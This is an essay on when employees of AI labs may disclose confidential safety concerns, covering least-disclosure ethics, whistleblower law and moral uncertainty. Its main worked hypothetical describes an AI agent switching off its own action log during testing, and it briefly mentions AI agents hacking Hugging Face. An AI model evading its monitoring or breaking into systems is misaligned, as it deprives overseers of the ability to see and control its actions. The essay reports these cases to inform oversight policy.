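On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies faced the problem of disclosing the danger without explaining how to cause it.

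The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They then told the public that there was no immediate threat and that the findings don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and didn't name an algorithm. Both companies said they would move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

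This works fairly well as a warning because people can act on it without knowing how to carry out the attack. A bank's engineers, for example, can start switching to the newer standards. Those standards come from public bodies, so people can adopt them without trusting the companies very much.

Withholding the details left people confused. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies didn't say whether their findings affect it. The government's notices were also hard to reconcile. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three agencies said in a statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Even the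 bare announcement carried some risk, since attackers could learn from it that there was something to find.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described in detail how the company's researchers had used a model to attack HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. Publishing them also gave outsiders some reason to believe the December announcement, because experts had been able to examine the company's previous claims.

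An insider can withhold the same kinds of information the companies did, but she doesn't have their authority to disclose the rest. The companies had the right to announce their own discoveries and broke no promise by doing so. The insider also has less credibility than two large companies whose findings the government has already acted on, so she may need to offer more evidence than they did.

### The rule of least disclosure

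An insider who has decided she must disclose something can aim to reveal as little as possible, to as few people as possible, while still giving someone who can reduce the danger a real chance to do so, and without misleading anyone.

Most of the rule follows from duties the employee already has. Even when the need to warn outweighs her promise of confidentiality, the promise still covers anything the warning doesn't require. Her duty not to injure people is a reason to leave out dangerous methods and private messages. She has met her duty to warn once the people who can act know enough to do so, and further detail only adds to the harm.

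The condition about misleading people is needed because a very short disclosure can be dishonest. An employee who reveals one failed test and leaves out 39 that the model passed may frighten people more than the facts justify, and so mislead them as she accuses her employer of doing.

The rule applies only once an employee has good enough reason to disclose. It makes disclosing easier to justify, since a smaller disclosure breaks less of her promise. But she still has to say enough to give people a real chance to act, which a letter as vague as Sharma's doesn't do.

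Its main weakness is that she has to guess how much to disclose. If she discloses too little at first, the company may deny it, find out who she is and restrict her access before she can say more. She can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what she would add if the first disclosure failed, and by asking the company in writing to preserve the records. Copying everything onto a private drive would be safer for her, but would itself break the promise and might expose other people's data.

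### A suppressed safety test

Nadia works at a lab that is six weeks from releasing an AI agent for managing companies' computer systems. In 8 of 200 runs of one of her tests, the agent switched off the log that records its actions. It passed the other 39 tests in the series. A director removed the failed test from the safety report, which now states that the agent "never interfered with its monitoring".

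The table applies the rule to what she has. Each column assumes that the people in the columns to its left have failed to act.

| What Nadia has | The board's safety committee | An outside assessor working with the lab | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that the report leaves out a failed test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The result of 8 in 200, and the 39 tests passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for repeating the test | Yes | Yes | No |
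| The commands the agent used to switch off the log | Yes | Only if the assessor can't repeat the test without them | No |
| The director's message removing the test | Yes | Only if the lab denies that anyone removed it | No |
| Colleagues' private comments about the test | No | No | No |
| The names of customers waiting for the agent | No | No | No |

She should begin with the committee, which can delay the release or correct the report. The company already owns nearly everything she has, so she can show it to the committee without breaking her promise to keep it from outsiders. She should leave out her colleagues' comments, because they add nothing to the test result and could embarrass people who were only thinking aloud.

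If the committee does nothing, Nadia may need to give the assessor only one sentence: "Ask for the monitoring test that isn't in the report." An assessor with enough access can then repeat the test, which gives far better evidence than her word. She should first find out in writing whether staff may talk to the assessor about unpublished tests, since after what happened to Korbak she would be unwise to rely on an unwritten understanding. If they may, telling the assessor wouldn't break her promise.

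She also has to plan backwards from the release. If the assessor needs two weeks to repeat the test and the lab needs one to respond, she has to contact the assessor at least three weeks before the release. That leaves the committee at most three weeks to act. If she waited for the committee until the day before the release, it would be too late for the later steps to help.

If both approaches fail and she decides that the danger justifies telling the public, she could say that the report is wrong, that the agent switched off its log in 8 of 200 runs of one test, and that it passed the other 39 tests. She would break her promise for only one result. Customers would know to keep a separate log that the agent can't reach, and the lab would have a precise claim to answer. If she said only that the lab had lost its way, she would keep her promise, but customers wouldn't know what to do. Publishing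 the whole folder would help them no more than the specific statement, and would show other people how to make the agent hide its actions.

The lab might instead fix the agent but leave the false sentence in the report. That would remove most of the danger, and so most of her reason to reveal the number. Readers would still believe something false about how the agent behaved in testing, so she should keep asking for a correction and refuse to put her name on the report.

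## Legal protection and official reporting channels

Nadia may be able to report the missing test without breaking her promise. If she works in California, a law that took effect in January 2026 may let her report it to the state's Attorney General, whatever her contract says.

The law can limit what Nadia promised in the first place, though she isn't free of a promise merely because her employer can't sue her for breaking it. If the law forbids a lab to buy silence towards the Attorney General, and both sides know this when she signs, the lab can't claim that she promised that silence. Some American contracts state such an exception outright. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, are immune from liability. Employers that leave notice of this immunity out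 of their confidentiality agreements lose the right to some kinds of damages. An employee whose agreement includes the notice never promised to keep the secret from officials when reporting a suspected violation in this way.

A lawful reporting channel makes it harder to justify going straight to a newspaper. An official can investigate without publishing anything, so a report to one breaks less of the employee's promise of confidentiality and gives less help to an attacker. Legal protection from dismissal also weakens the case for silence. Bellaby excuses most insiders who would suffer severely for disclosing, but they have less of an excuse if the law actually protects their jobs. None of this holds if the channel doesn't work in practice, for example because the office never reads its reports.

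### The English public-interest defence

In Gartside v Outram (1856), a firm of wool brokers asked an English court to stop a former clerk from revealing its dealings. The clerk answered that the firm had been defrauding its customers. The judge held that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", so an employer who tells a clerk about a fraud can't demand silence about it.

The iniquity rule gives little protection to an insider whose employer is breaking no law, but later judges widened it. In Initial Services v Putterill (1968), a laundry company's former sales manager had given the Daily Mail papers that he said showed price-fixing and a misleading excuse for a price rise. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out his defence. Lord Denning thought the exception to confidentiality covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest. He added that an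 employee should normally tell someone with a proper interest in knowing, such as the police for a crime, though a newspaper might sometimes be the right choice.

Lion Laboratories v Evans (1984) comes closest to the situation at an AI lab. Two former employees gave the Daily Express internal papers that cast doubt on the accuracy of the company's breath-testing machine, which the police used to prosecute drivers. The court let the newspaper publish because an inaccurate machine could lead to innocent people being convicted. The newspaper didn't have to show that the company had done anything wrong, though one judge warned against creating a "mole's charter".

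The 1856 rule resembles Shiffrin's view of promises, under which the employer never had a claim to silence about the fraud. The later cases are closer to Ross's view, since the judges accepted that the employees owed a duty of confidence and asked whether the public interest outweighed it. The newer approach covers more dangers, but it gives less guidance to an employee deciding whether to send a file, because she can't be sure how a judge will weigh her duty against the public interest.

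### American contracts and the complaint about OpenAI

American courts refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In Lachman v. Sperry-Sun (1972), an oil driller hired a surveying company and made it promise to keep the results confidential. The surveyors found that the well slanted under a neighbour's land, and they told the neighbour. The driller sued for breach of contract and lost, because the court would not enforce a promise to conceal what looked like theft.

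This protects an insider from a lawsuit but not from being fired. Most American employers may fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so she also needs a rule against retaliation.

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has banned any action to impede someone from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

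In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company made staff waive whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that its non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Sam Altman that year about the alleged restrictions, according to Grassley's office.

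If the allegations were true, OpenAI had no right to ask employees to keep quiet to the SEC, and an employee who reported a securities violation broke no promise the company was entitled to demand. But securities law mostly concerns what companies tell investors, so it would cover Ruth's failing safeguard only if her lab had misled investors about it.

### Who may report what, and to whom

The table compares three laws in force with the main federal proposal in the United States.

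| Law | Who is protected | Concerns covered | Who may receive the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; for violations of law, all employees | "Catastrophic" risks; violations of law, including misleading safety statements | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers able to act | In force since 1 January 2026 |
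| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998 | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to anyone's health or safety, concealment of these | Employer, lawyer, listed regulators; the press under strict conditions | Whistleblowing rules in force since 1999 |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants, people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public under conditions | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
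| S. 1792 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, weak security, failure to deal with serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers able to act | A bill, not law |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but METR (2026) notes that most of its obligations apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to exceed the computing threshold as of January 2026. An employee of another lab may therefore not know whether the law covers her.

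The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Ruth's worry about pathogens probably qualifies, and as a safety tester she is probably among the protected staff. It is less clear whether Marek, who maintains the computers, is protected. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition of protected staff to include anyone who works on information security, or only the team responsible for catastrophic risks.

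Another part of the law may be more useful to Nadia. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A director who deleted a failed test before approving the report could hardly claim good faith. Any employee may report a violation to the authorities, so one who learns that her work is supporting such a deception has a lawful way to correct it.

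If a lab punishes an employee for a protected report, she has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her concerns may not have been about catastrophic risks.

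The fine for retaliating is at most $10,000 per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is like a $2 fine for a person who earns $100,000. LawAI expects lawsuits by whistleblowers to be a better deterrent, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's unclear remedies and lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for weakening the protections and narrowing who qualifies for them.

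OpenAI opposed SB 53 at first. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still described the state as at the beginning of implementation.

British law is much broader. A worker must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of the listed wrongs or dangers. A danger to one person is enough, even if nobody is breaking the law. Any contract term, including a non-disparagement clause, is void insofar as it would stop her from making a protected disclosure.

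In the EU, the AI Office opened its reporting tool before the law protected the people who used it. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that until 2 August 2026 users had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU whistleblower directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act. The Commission began enforcing the Act on the same date, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the directive, employees don't violate their confidentiality agreements by disclosing information they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal a breach. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report.

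Grassley and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the US Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the health and labour committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the Act's best chance of a vote. The Act would entitle a whistleblower who suffered retaliation to her job back and double back pay, and no contract could waive her rights. It also covers any security failure that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, so it would fit a disclosure like William Saunders's about access controls at OpenAI.

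### Dangers that break no law

If Ruth's safeguard could lead to 20 deaths, she could report that in London to her employer or a suitable regulator and be protected. In California, the danger would fall below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so she would be protected if she reported a broken law or a misleading safety statement, but not the danger alone. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and points out that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. In most other American states she would need to find a violation of law, which is an odd requirement for a safety tester, whose job is to find dangers that no law covers yet.

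Even a real break-in can fall outside SB 53, California's AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face incident, and that state senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake.

SB 53's provision on catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. An engineer in California who shared Sofia Liguori's objection to a Pentagon contract could not use the provision if the government's conduct was lawful. Economists who think their lab is hiding research on job losses could not use it either.

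The EU directive protects only reports of breaches, but this protection is better than it first appears because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignores a danger may therefore be breaking the law. S. 1792 has a similar effect because it counts a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" as a violation in itself.

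SB 53 does not require companies to tell the state about every catastrophic danger they find. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law therefore places a moral responsibility on employees far greater than the legal one it places on companies. This seems right for the few people whom the law clearly protects. Their unprotected colleagues have a better reason than they do to leave reporting a danger to someone else.

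### Disclosure to the press

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects someone who goes to a journalist. A social media post isn't a protected report either, even if it reveals no secret, so a lab could dismiss an employee for posting it without breaking SB 53.

British law protects a worker who goes to the press only if she reasonably believes that what she says is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances. She must normally also have told her employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, though the law drops this requirement for exceptionally serious failures. The EU directive protects people who go public if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public or that an authority would do nothing useful.

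Someone who took both the promise and the danger seriously would choose roughly these conditions. The American laws omit a case they should cover, in which an employee tells every suitable official and none of them acts. The press can also prompt officials to act. As *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts, Christopher Wylie risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements to reveal how Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, and a series of federal inquiries followed.

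### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Whether people use official channels depends partly on what they expect to happen if they do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources. They give many results as ranges because some facts were missing.

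At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, though at least a third also seemed to bear a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent, and 43 to 57 percent suffered career damage. Four received death threats. 20 to 33 percent had been complicit in the wrong they reported, so Davis's theory of complicity fits only a minority.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside, but at least 83 percent made their last report outside. At least 40 percent had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on what they said.

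The sample can't show how often internal reports fail. Employees rarely become famous whistleblowers when a manager fixes a problem they raised privately, so the sample leaves out most cases in which internal reporting worked. It also includes only people who reported successfully, and 73 percent of the cases took place in the United States. Even without these biases, an even split in a sample of 30 would be consistent with anywhere from about a third to two thirds of all whistleblowers reporting internally first. Beri and Baker acknowledge the main biases, but note that a separate study also found people turning to more independent recipients over time.

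They recommend financial rewards, anonymous reporting and enough staff to read the reports. Enough staff may be the hardest of these to get. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to sift them. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

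### Reporting inside a lab

Labs have also promised internal reporting channels. Under Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it. The company also promised to protect them from retaliation and let them take complaints about that officer to the board. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A company may treat whistleblowers well under an unpublished policy, but outsiders can't assess it.

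SB 53 now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for the staff the law covers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

According to LawAI, these rules let an employee use the anonymous channel if she sincerely believes there is a danger, but protect her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. If her evidence is thin and someone identifies her, she may have no claim under that section, even though she used the channel as the law intended.

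The account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shows why staff might hesitate even to approach the board. He said in a June 2024 interview that he had written a memo about the company's weak security and shared it with board members after a serious incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him. OpenAI dismissed him for leaking, but he said he had only sent three outside researchers a safety document with the sensitive parts removed. The company said the concerns he raised internally did not lead to his dismissal.

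Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this or the dispute over the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026. But such disputes can make staff more cautious even if they don't know who was right. Staff have better reason to trust a channel if they can find out who reads the reports and what happened after earlier ones. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of covered employees' reports every year, which may help a little. A lab could publish similar summaries of its internal reports much sooner.

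### When the recipients are misleading the public

De George's test requires an employee to exhaust internal channels, up to the board, before going public. Current laws in California, Britain and the EU require less, letting people report to a suitable official without first telling their employer.

An employee has good reasons to report a concern inside the lab first. A manager may know why a test result is wrong, or may fix the problem before it harms anyone, and the employee keeps her promise of confidentiality. But these reasons are much weaker when the people who receive the reports are the ones deceiving the public.

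In 2014 Tyler Shultz, an employee at the blood-testing company Theranos, emailed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, about unreliable tests and poor quality checks. The company's president, Ramesh Balwani, replied scornfully, and Shultz resigned. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board and believed Holmes. In 2015 Tyler Shultz's former colleague Erika Cheung went outside the company and wrote to the federal laboratory regulator. Her letter brought in inspectors, who found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate jeopardy. Juries later convicted both Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

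Shultz's email to Holmes was still reasonable, because she might have had an innocent explanation, and he learned a good deal from the reply. But he clearly did not also need to persuade every director before telling a regulator. Each attempt would have given the company more warning and time to prepare its lawyers, while patients kept relying on the tests.

So an employee should only have to report internally to people who could fix the problem and might be willing to. She can get a second opinion on her evidence from a colleague she trusts or a lawyer. To skip the usual recipients, she needs some evidence that they are part of the deception, because almost anyone whose complaint has failed can come to believe that the managers are corrupt. Nadia has the message in which the director removed the test. If he sits on the safety committee, she can take it to another member, and if the whole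 committee approved the false report, she can go directly to the Attorney General.

None of this justifies going straight to the press, because the Attorney General has no stake in the lab's report and can examine the evidence in private. But LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company isn't breaking the law. It also notes that the state's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change what they are doing. Nadia's case is stronger than most because the lab's report contains a false statement, which probably breaks the law.

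She also has only six weeks before her lab releases the agent, and EU authorities normally have three months to tell a whistleblower what they have done about a report. She should give the official the release date and ask for an answer while there is still time to warn customers. If she gets no answer, she will have a much better reason to go public than she had at the start, though SB 53 won't protect her job if she does.

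## Weighing silence against disclosure under moral uncertainty

If the Attorney General doesn't answer in time, Nadia has to decide whether to warn customers publicly. A disclosure can be wrong, permissible, required or supererogatory (better than silence but beyond what duty demands), so she may have neither a duty to speak nor a duty to keep quiet.

Different disclosures in the same case can call for different moral judgments. It would be wrong for Nadia to publish the commands that the agent used to switch off its log. She ought to tell the board's safety committee about the missing test, since doing so would do her little harm. She is free to say at a conference that labs publish too few of their failed tests, or to say nothing. Telling customers about the failures, if it meant losing her career, may be good but beyond her duty. People who argue about whether Nadia "should blow the whistle"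 won't settle the question if one of them is thinking of publishing the commands and another of telling the committee.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how an action can be supererogatory, meaning morally good but optional. The usual answer is that people have lives of their own, and morality can require them to give up only so much for others. So whether Nadia has to warn the customers depends partly on how much she would lose by doing so, and also on whether reporting failures is a favour to other people or an ordinary part of her job.

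### A last resort or part of the job

Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, divide the main theories into two families. On "extrema ratio" (last resort) views, whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of individual conscience. On "deontic" views, it is an ordinary duty of people who work in an organisation, and one of the ways the organisation corrects its mistakes. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, explain that defenders of the last-resort view often borrow arguments from the literature on civil disobedience.

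According to the publisher's summary of Ceva and Bocchiola's *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. It becomes a duty when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability.

*Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* (Ceva and Mokrosinska, 2022) explains how such a duty arises. An institution consists of roles, and each role gives its holder powers to use for certain purposes. The roles depend on one another, so the institution works only if people use their powers properly. When someone doesn't, anyone else in the institution may ask for an explanation and should help to put things right. For example, an academic may ask a colleague to explain a paper that seems to copy someone else's work, for reasons beyond the colleague's agreement to a code of conduct. Other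 considerations can outweigh this duty, and in practice it applies only to people in a position to learn of the failure.

An insider has to explain why she spoke under the last-resort view, and why she stayed silent under the ordinary-duty view. The ordinary-duty view seems right for reports inside a lab. When Ruth tells her managers about the failing safeguard, she is doing her job as a tester, and a lab that treats her as a hero or a rebel has misunderstood that job.

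The ordinary-duty view has awkward consequences, though. If the duty to report depends on an organisation's practices of accountability, people at a lab without them seem to have less of a duty than people at a lab with good ones. Ceva and Bocchiola could reply that everyone at the first lab ought to help set them up, but Ruth couldn't do that in a month. The view also assumes that the institution is worth keeping in working order. Ceva and Mokrosinska allow that holding people to account can lead to reform, but an employee who thinks that nobody should be building such powerful systems wants the work to stop rather than the lab to be reformed.

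Ceva and Mokrosinska extend the duty to society as a whole, which they regard as a network of interdependent institutions. This gives Ruth a reason to care about a failure that her own lab ignores. But going outside the lab raises a further problem, because these duties hold between members of one society and a pathogen would spread across borders. Ceva and Mokrosinska accept that people may have other reasons to act on behalf of foreigners, such as humanitarian ones, so Ruth's reason to protect people abroad would be the ordinary duty to warn.

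Santoro wants whistleblowing to remain a last resort rather than become a common practice. Some critics also worry that routine reporting makes colleagues distrust one another, but it could instead help them trust each other. In *Endogenous institutional trustworthiness*, Ceva, Bocchiola and Giunta Martino examine when people in an institution have good grounds to trust that their combined work will keep it functioning. A tester has better grounds for that trust if she knows that the other testers report what they find. This argument applies only to internal reports, so it makes sense to treat internal reporting as an ordinary duty and the release of confidential information to the public as a last resort.

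### How much a duty can cost

Burri and Christie, in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, describe two mudslide cases. In the first, mud is heading for a village and will kill two people unless you run and warn them. You have to go if it only means missing a film, but not if there is a real risk that the mud will bury you on the way. In the second, the mud will kill two villagers only if you set it moving by crossing a certain passage. Most moral philosophers agree that you may not cross, even to escape a murderer who will kill you if you wait.

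Burri and Christie explain the difference by appealing to the value of running your own life. An unlimited duty to help could take up all of a person's time and money, whereas a duty not to contribute to harm only rules out some options and usually leaves plenty of others.

How much Ruth must be willing to lose therefore depends on whether she merely knows about a danger or is also contributing to it. If she merely knows, Barry and Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty*, would ask her to accept only a moderate loss. They use "required cost" for the most a person must give up, and "necessary cost" for what she would have to give up to achieve the result. If the necessary cost is higher than the required cost, she has no duty to act, and if she acts anyway she does more than she had to.

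Nobody has worked out what "moderate" means in dollars. If a warning could well prevent deaths, a lost bonus and a few unpleasant months of job hunting seem moderate. Giving up most of a family's savings, as Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was doing at OpenAI, seems more than a duty to help can normally require. Unvested equity, which Jacob Coxon gave up at Anthropic, is a smaller sacrifice than its dollar value suggests, because a person who never receives it is no poorer than before.

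If a lab's share price is high partly because investors believe a false statement about safety, an employee who owns shares would lose money when the truth came out. But the deception created the value she would lose, so she can hardly cite that loss as a reason to let the deception continue. Salaries mostly don't raise this problem.

The chance of success matters too. Barry and Øverland note that a person may be obliged in principle to sacrifice a great deal, but should sacrifice much less in practice if the effort would probably fail. Ruth is therefore not obliged to ruin herself by giving a warning that nobody will act on.

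Barry and Øverland argue that people who fail in an easy duty to help may later owe a much larger sacrifice. Suppose Ruth could have written to the board in the first week, but put it off to avoid an awkward meeting. The model comes out tomorrow, and now only a public statement that would end her career could warn anyone. She can't simply answer that a career is too much to ask, because she chose not to give the warning when it was easy. Burri and Christie agree that it can be fair for people in this position to bear burdens they could have avoided earlier. This gives even a fairly selfish employee a good reason to report early.

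Rank matters mainly because senior people are more likely to have approved what went wrong, and approving it turns a duty to help into a duty to stop contributing. The size of a loss also depends on how it affects the person's life. A director who forfeits $20 million and is still rich gives up less than a junior tester who loses $50,000 and the right to live in the country. Even so, a junior tester who wrote a false sentence in a safety report can't leave it there just because her job is insecure.

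Some philosophers think the debate puts too little weight on the insider's own life. Bouville notes that one book on professional ethics lists self-interest among the "impediments to responsible action". Vie, in *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?*, argues that a rule requiring scientists to report misconduct would be too demanding, because reporting can be self-destructive. Vie adds that a choice between reporting and not reporting leaves out other options. In a lab, these might include refusing to sign a safety report or asking about a missing test in front of the whole team. An employee who can't risk going public may still have a duty to take these less risky steps.

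### Whether promises outrank warnings

Many non-consequentialists rank negative duties, which are duties not to wrong or harm people, above positive duties to help them. An insider could use this ranking to argue for silence, since she would wrong the company by breaking her promise but would only fail to help strangers by keeping it.

The ranking is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. Frances Kamm replies that the cases aren't equal. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the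 boy back to life.

Warren Quinn's version of the ranking avoids much of this dispute. Quinn argues that people's right not to be harmed by others is stronger than their right to be protected by them, so doing harm requires a much better justification than allowing it. This is compatible with thinking that Smith and Jones are equally wicked, since neither had any justification.

Even on Quinn's version, promises don't always come before warnings, because the ranking holds only when other things are equal, and breaking a confidence is rarely as bad as a death. Ross's passer-by rightly breaks a promise to help the accident victims. The ranking matters more when the stakes are similar. If a disclosure would wreck one colleague's career to save another's, the insider should probably keep quiet.

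It is also doubtful that a safety tester who says nothing only allows harm. The encyclopedia mentions an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. The actor seems to do harm to the audience, not just allow it, although philosophers disagree about such cases. If other people rely on Ruth to report failed tests, her silence may be more like the actor's absence than a stranger's decision not to get involved.

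The ranking doesn't settle what to do when the insider is helping to deceive people, because the duty not to take part in a deception is a negative duty, like the duty to keep a promise. Davis's theory of complicity relies on this duty. Priya, whose paper the company cites to support a false announcement, therefore has negative duties favoring both silence and disclosure. Marek only maintains the computers, so he doesn't have this conflict, and the argument for silence still has some force for him.

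Priya's duty may still be weaker than that of the managers who wrote the announcement. Barry and Øverland place enabling harm between doing harm and allowing it, and hold that people who enable harm usually have stricter responsibilities than those who merely allow it. Priya is probably an enabler, because she makes the announcement believable but didn't write it.

An employee can usually keep her promise and stay out of a deception by refusing to work on it. The two duties conflict only when something she has already done is still misleading people and only a confidential fact would correct it. Disclosure would then repair a wrong she contributed to. Boot holds that obligations to remedy a wrong are not optional, and that people are blameworthy for ignoring them, but that other moral reasons, such as avoiding harm to others, can outweigh them. So complicity removes the promise's automatic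 priority over disclosure, but she still has to weigh the two.

### A small credence in duty-based ethics

Someone who judges acts mainly by their results may still have reason to take duty-based ethics into account if she gives it even a small chance of being right, much as people carry an umbrella when rain is unlikely.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe several ways to choose between options under moral uncertainty. The one with the most support is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. You score each option's choiceworthiness on each moral view, multiply each score by your credence in that view, and add up the results for each option.

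In a hypothetical case, Leila's lab has named her team in an announcement that its new model is safe, but she knows that the model failed an important test. She has signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-disparagement clause. She could stay silent, leak the full test report to a newspaper, or warn the public, without revealing secrets, that she thinks the announcement is too reassuring.

Leila takes three moral views seriously. On the promise-keeping view, a leak is very bad, and a public warning is slightly bad because it is disloyal. On the non-complicity view, silence is very bad because it supports the deception. A public warning is better, but readers still won't know what is false. On the outcome view, the leak does the most good, but the benefit is modest because the report could help attackers as well as customers.

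| Option | Promise-keeping | Non-complicity | Outcome | Expected score with credences 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Expected score with credences 0.05, 0.35, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | −10 | 0 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Full leak | −10 | 0 | +2 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Public warning without secrets | −1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −0.15 |

With the first set of credences, the leak's expected score is

0.2 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = −0.8.

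The public warning scores 0 and ranks first because it isn't very bad on any of the three views, although it isn't the best option on any of them. In the second set of credences, Leila has moved 0.15 from promise-keeping to non-complicity, and the leak ranks first. If her credence in the outcome view stays at 0.6, the leak overtakes the public warning when her credence in promise-keeping drops below about 0.13.

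Silence does badly in both cases. It would beat the warning only if Leila's credences were something like 0.7 in promise-keeping, 0.05 in non-complicity and 0.25 in the outcome view, and even then only narrowly.

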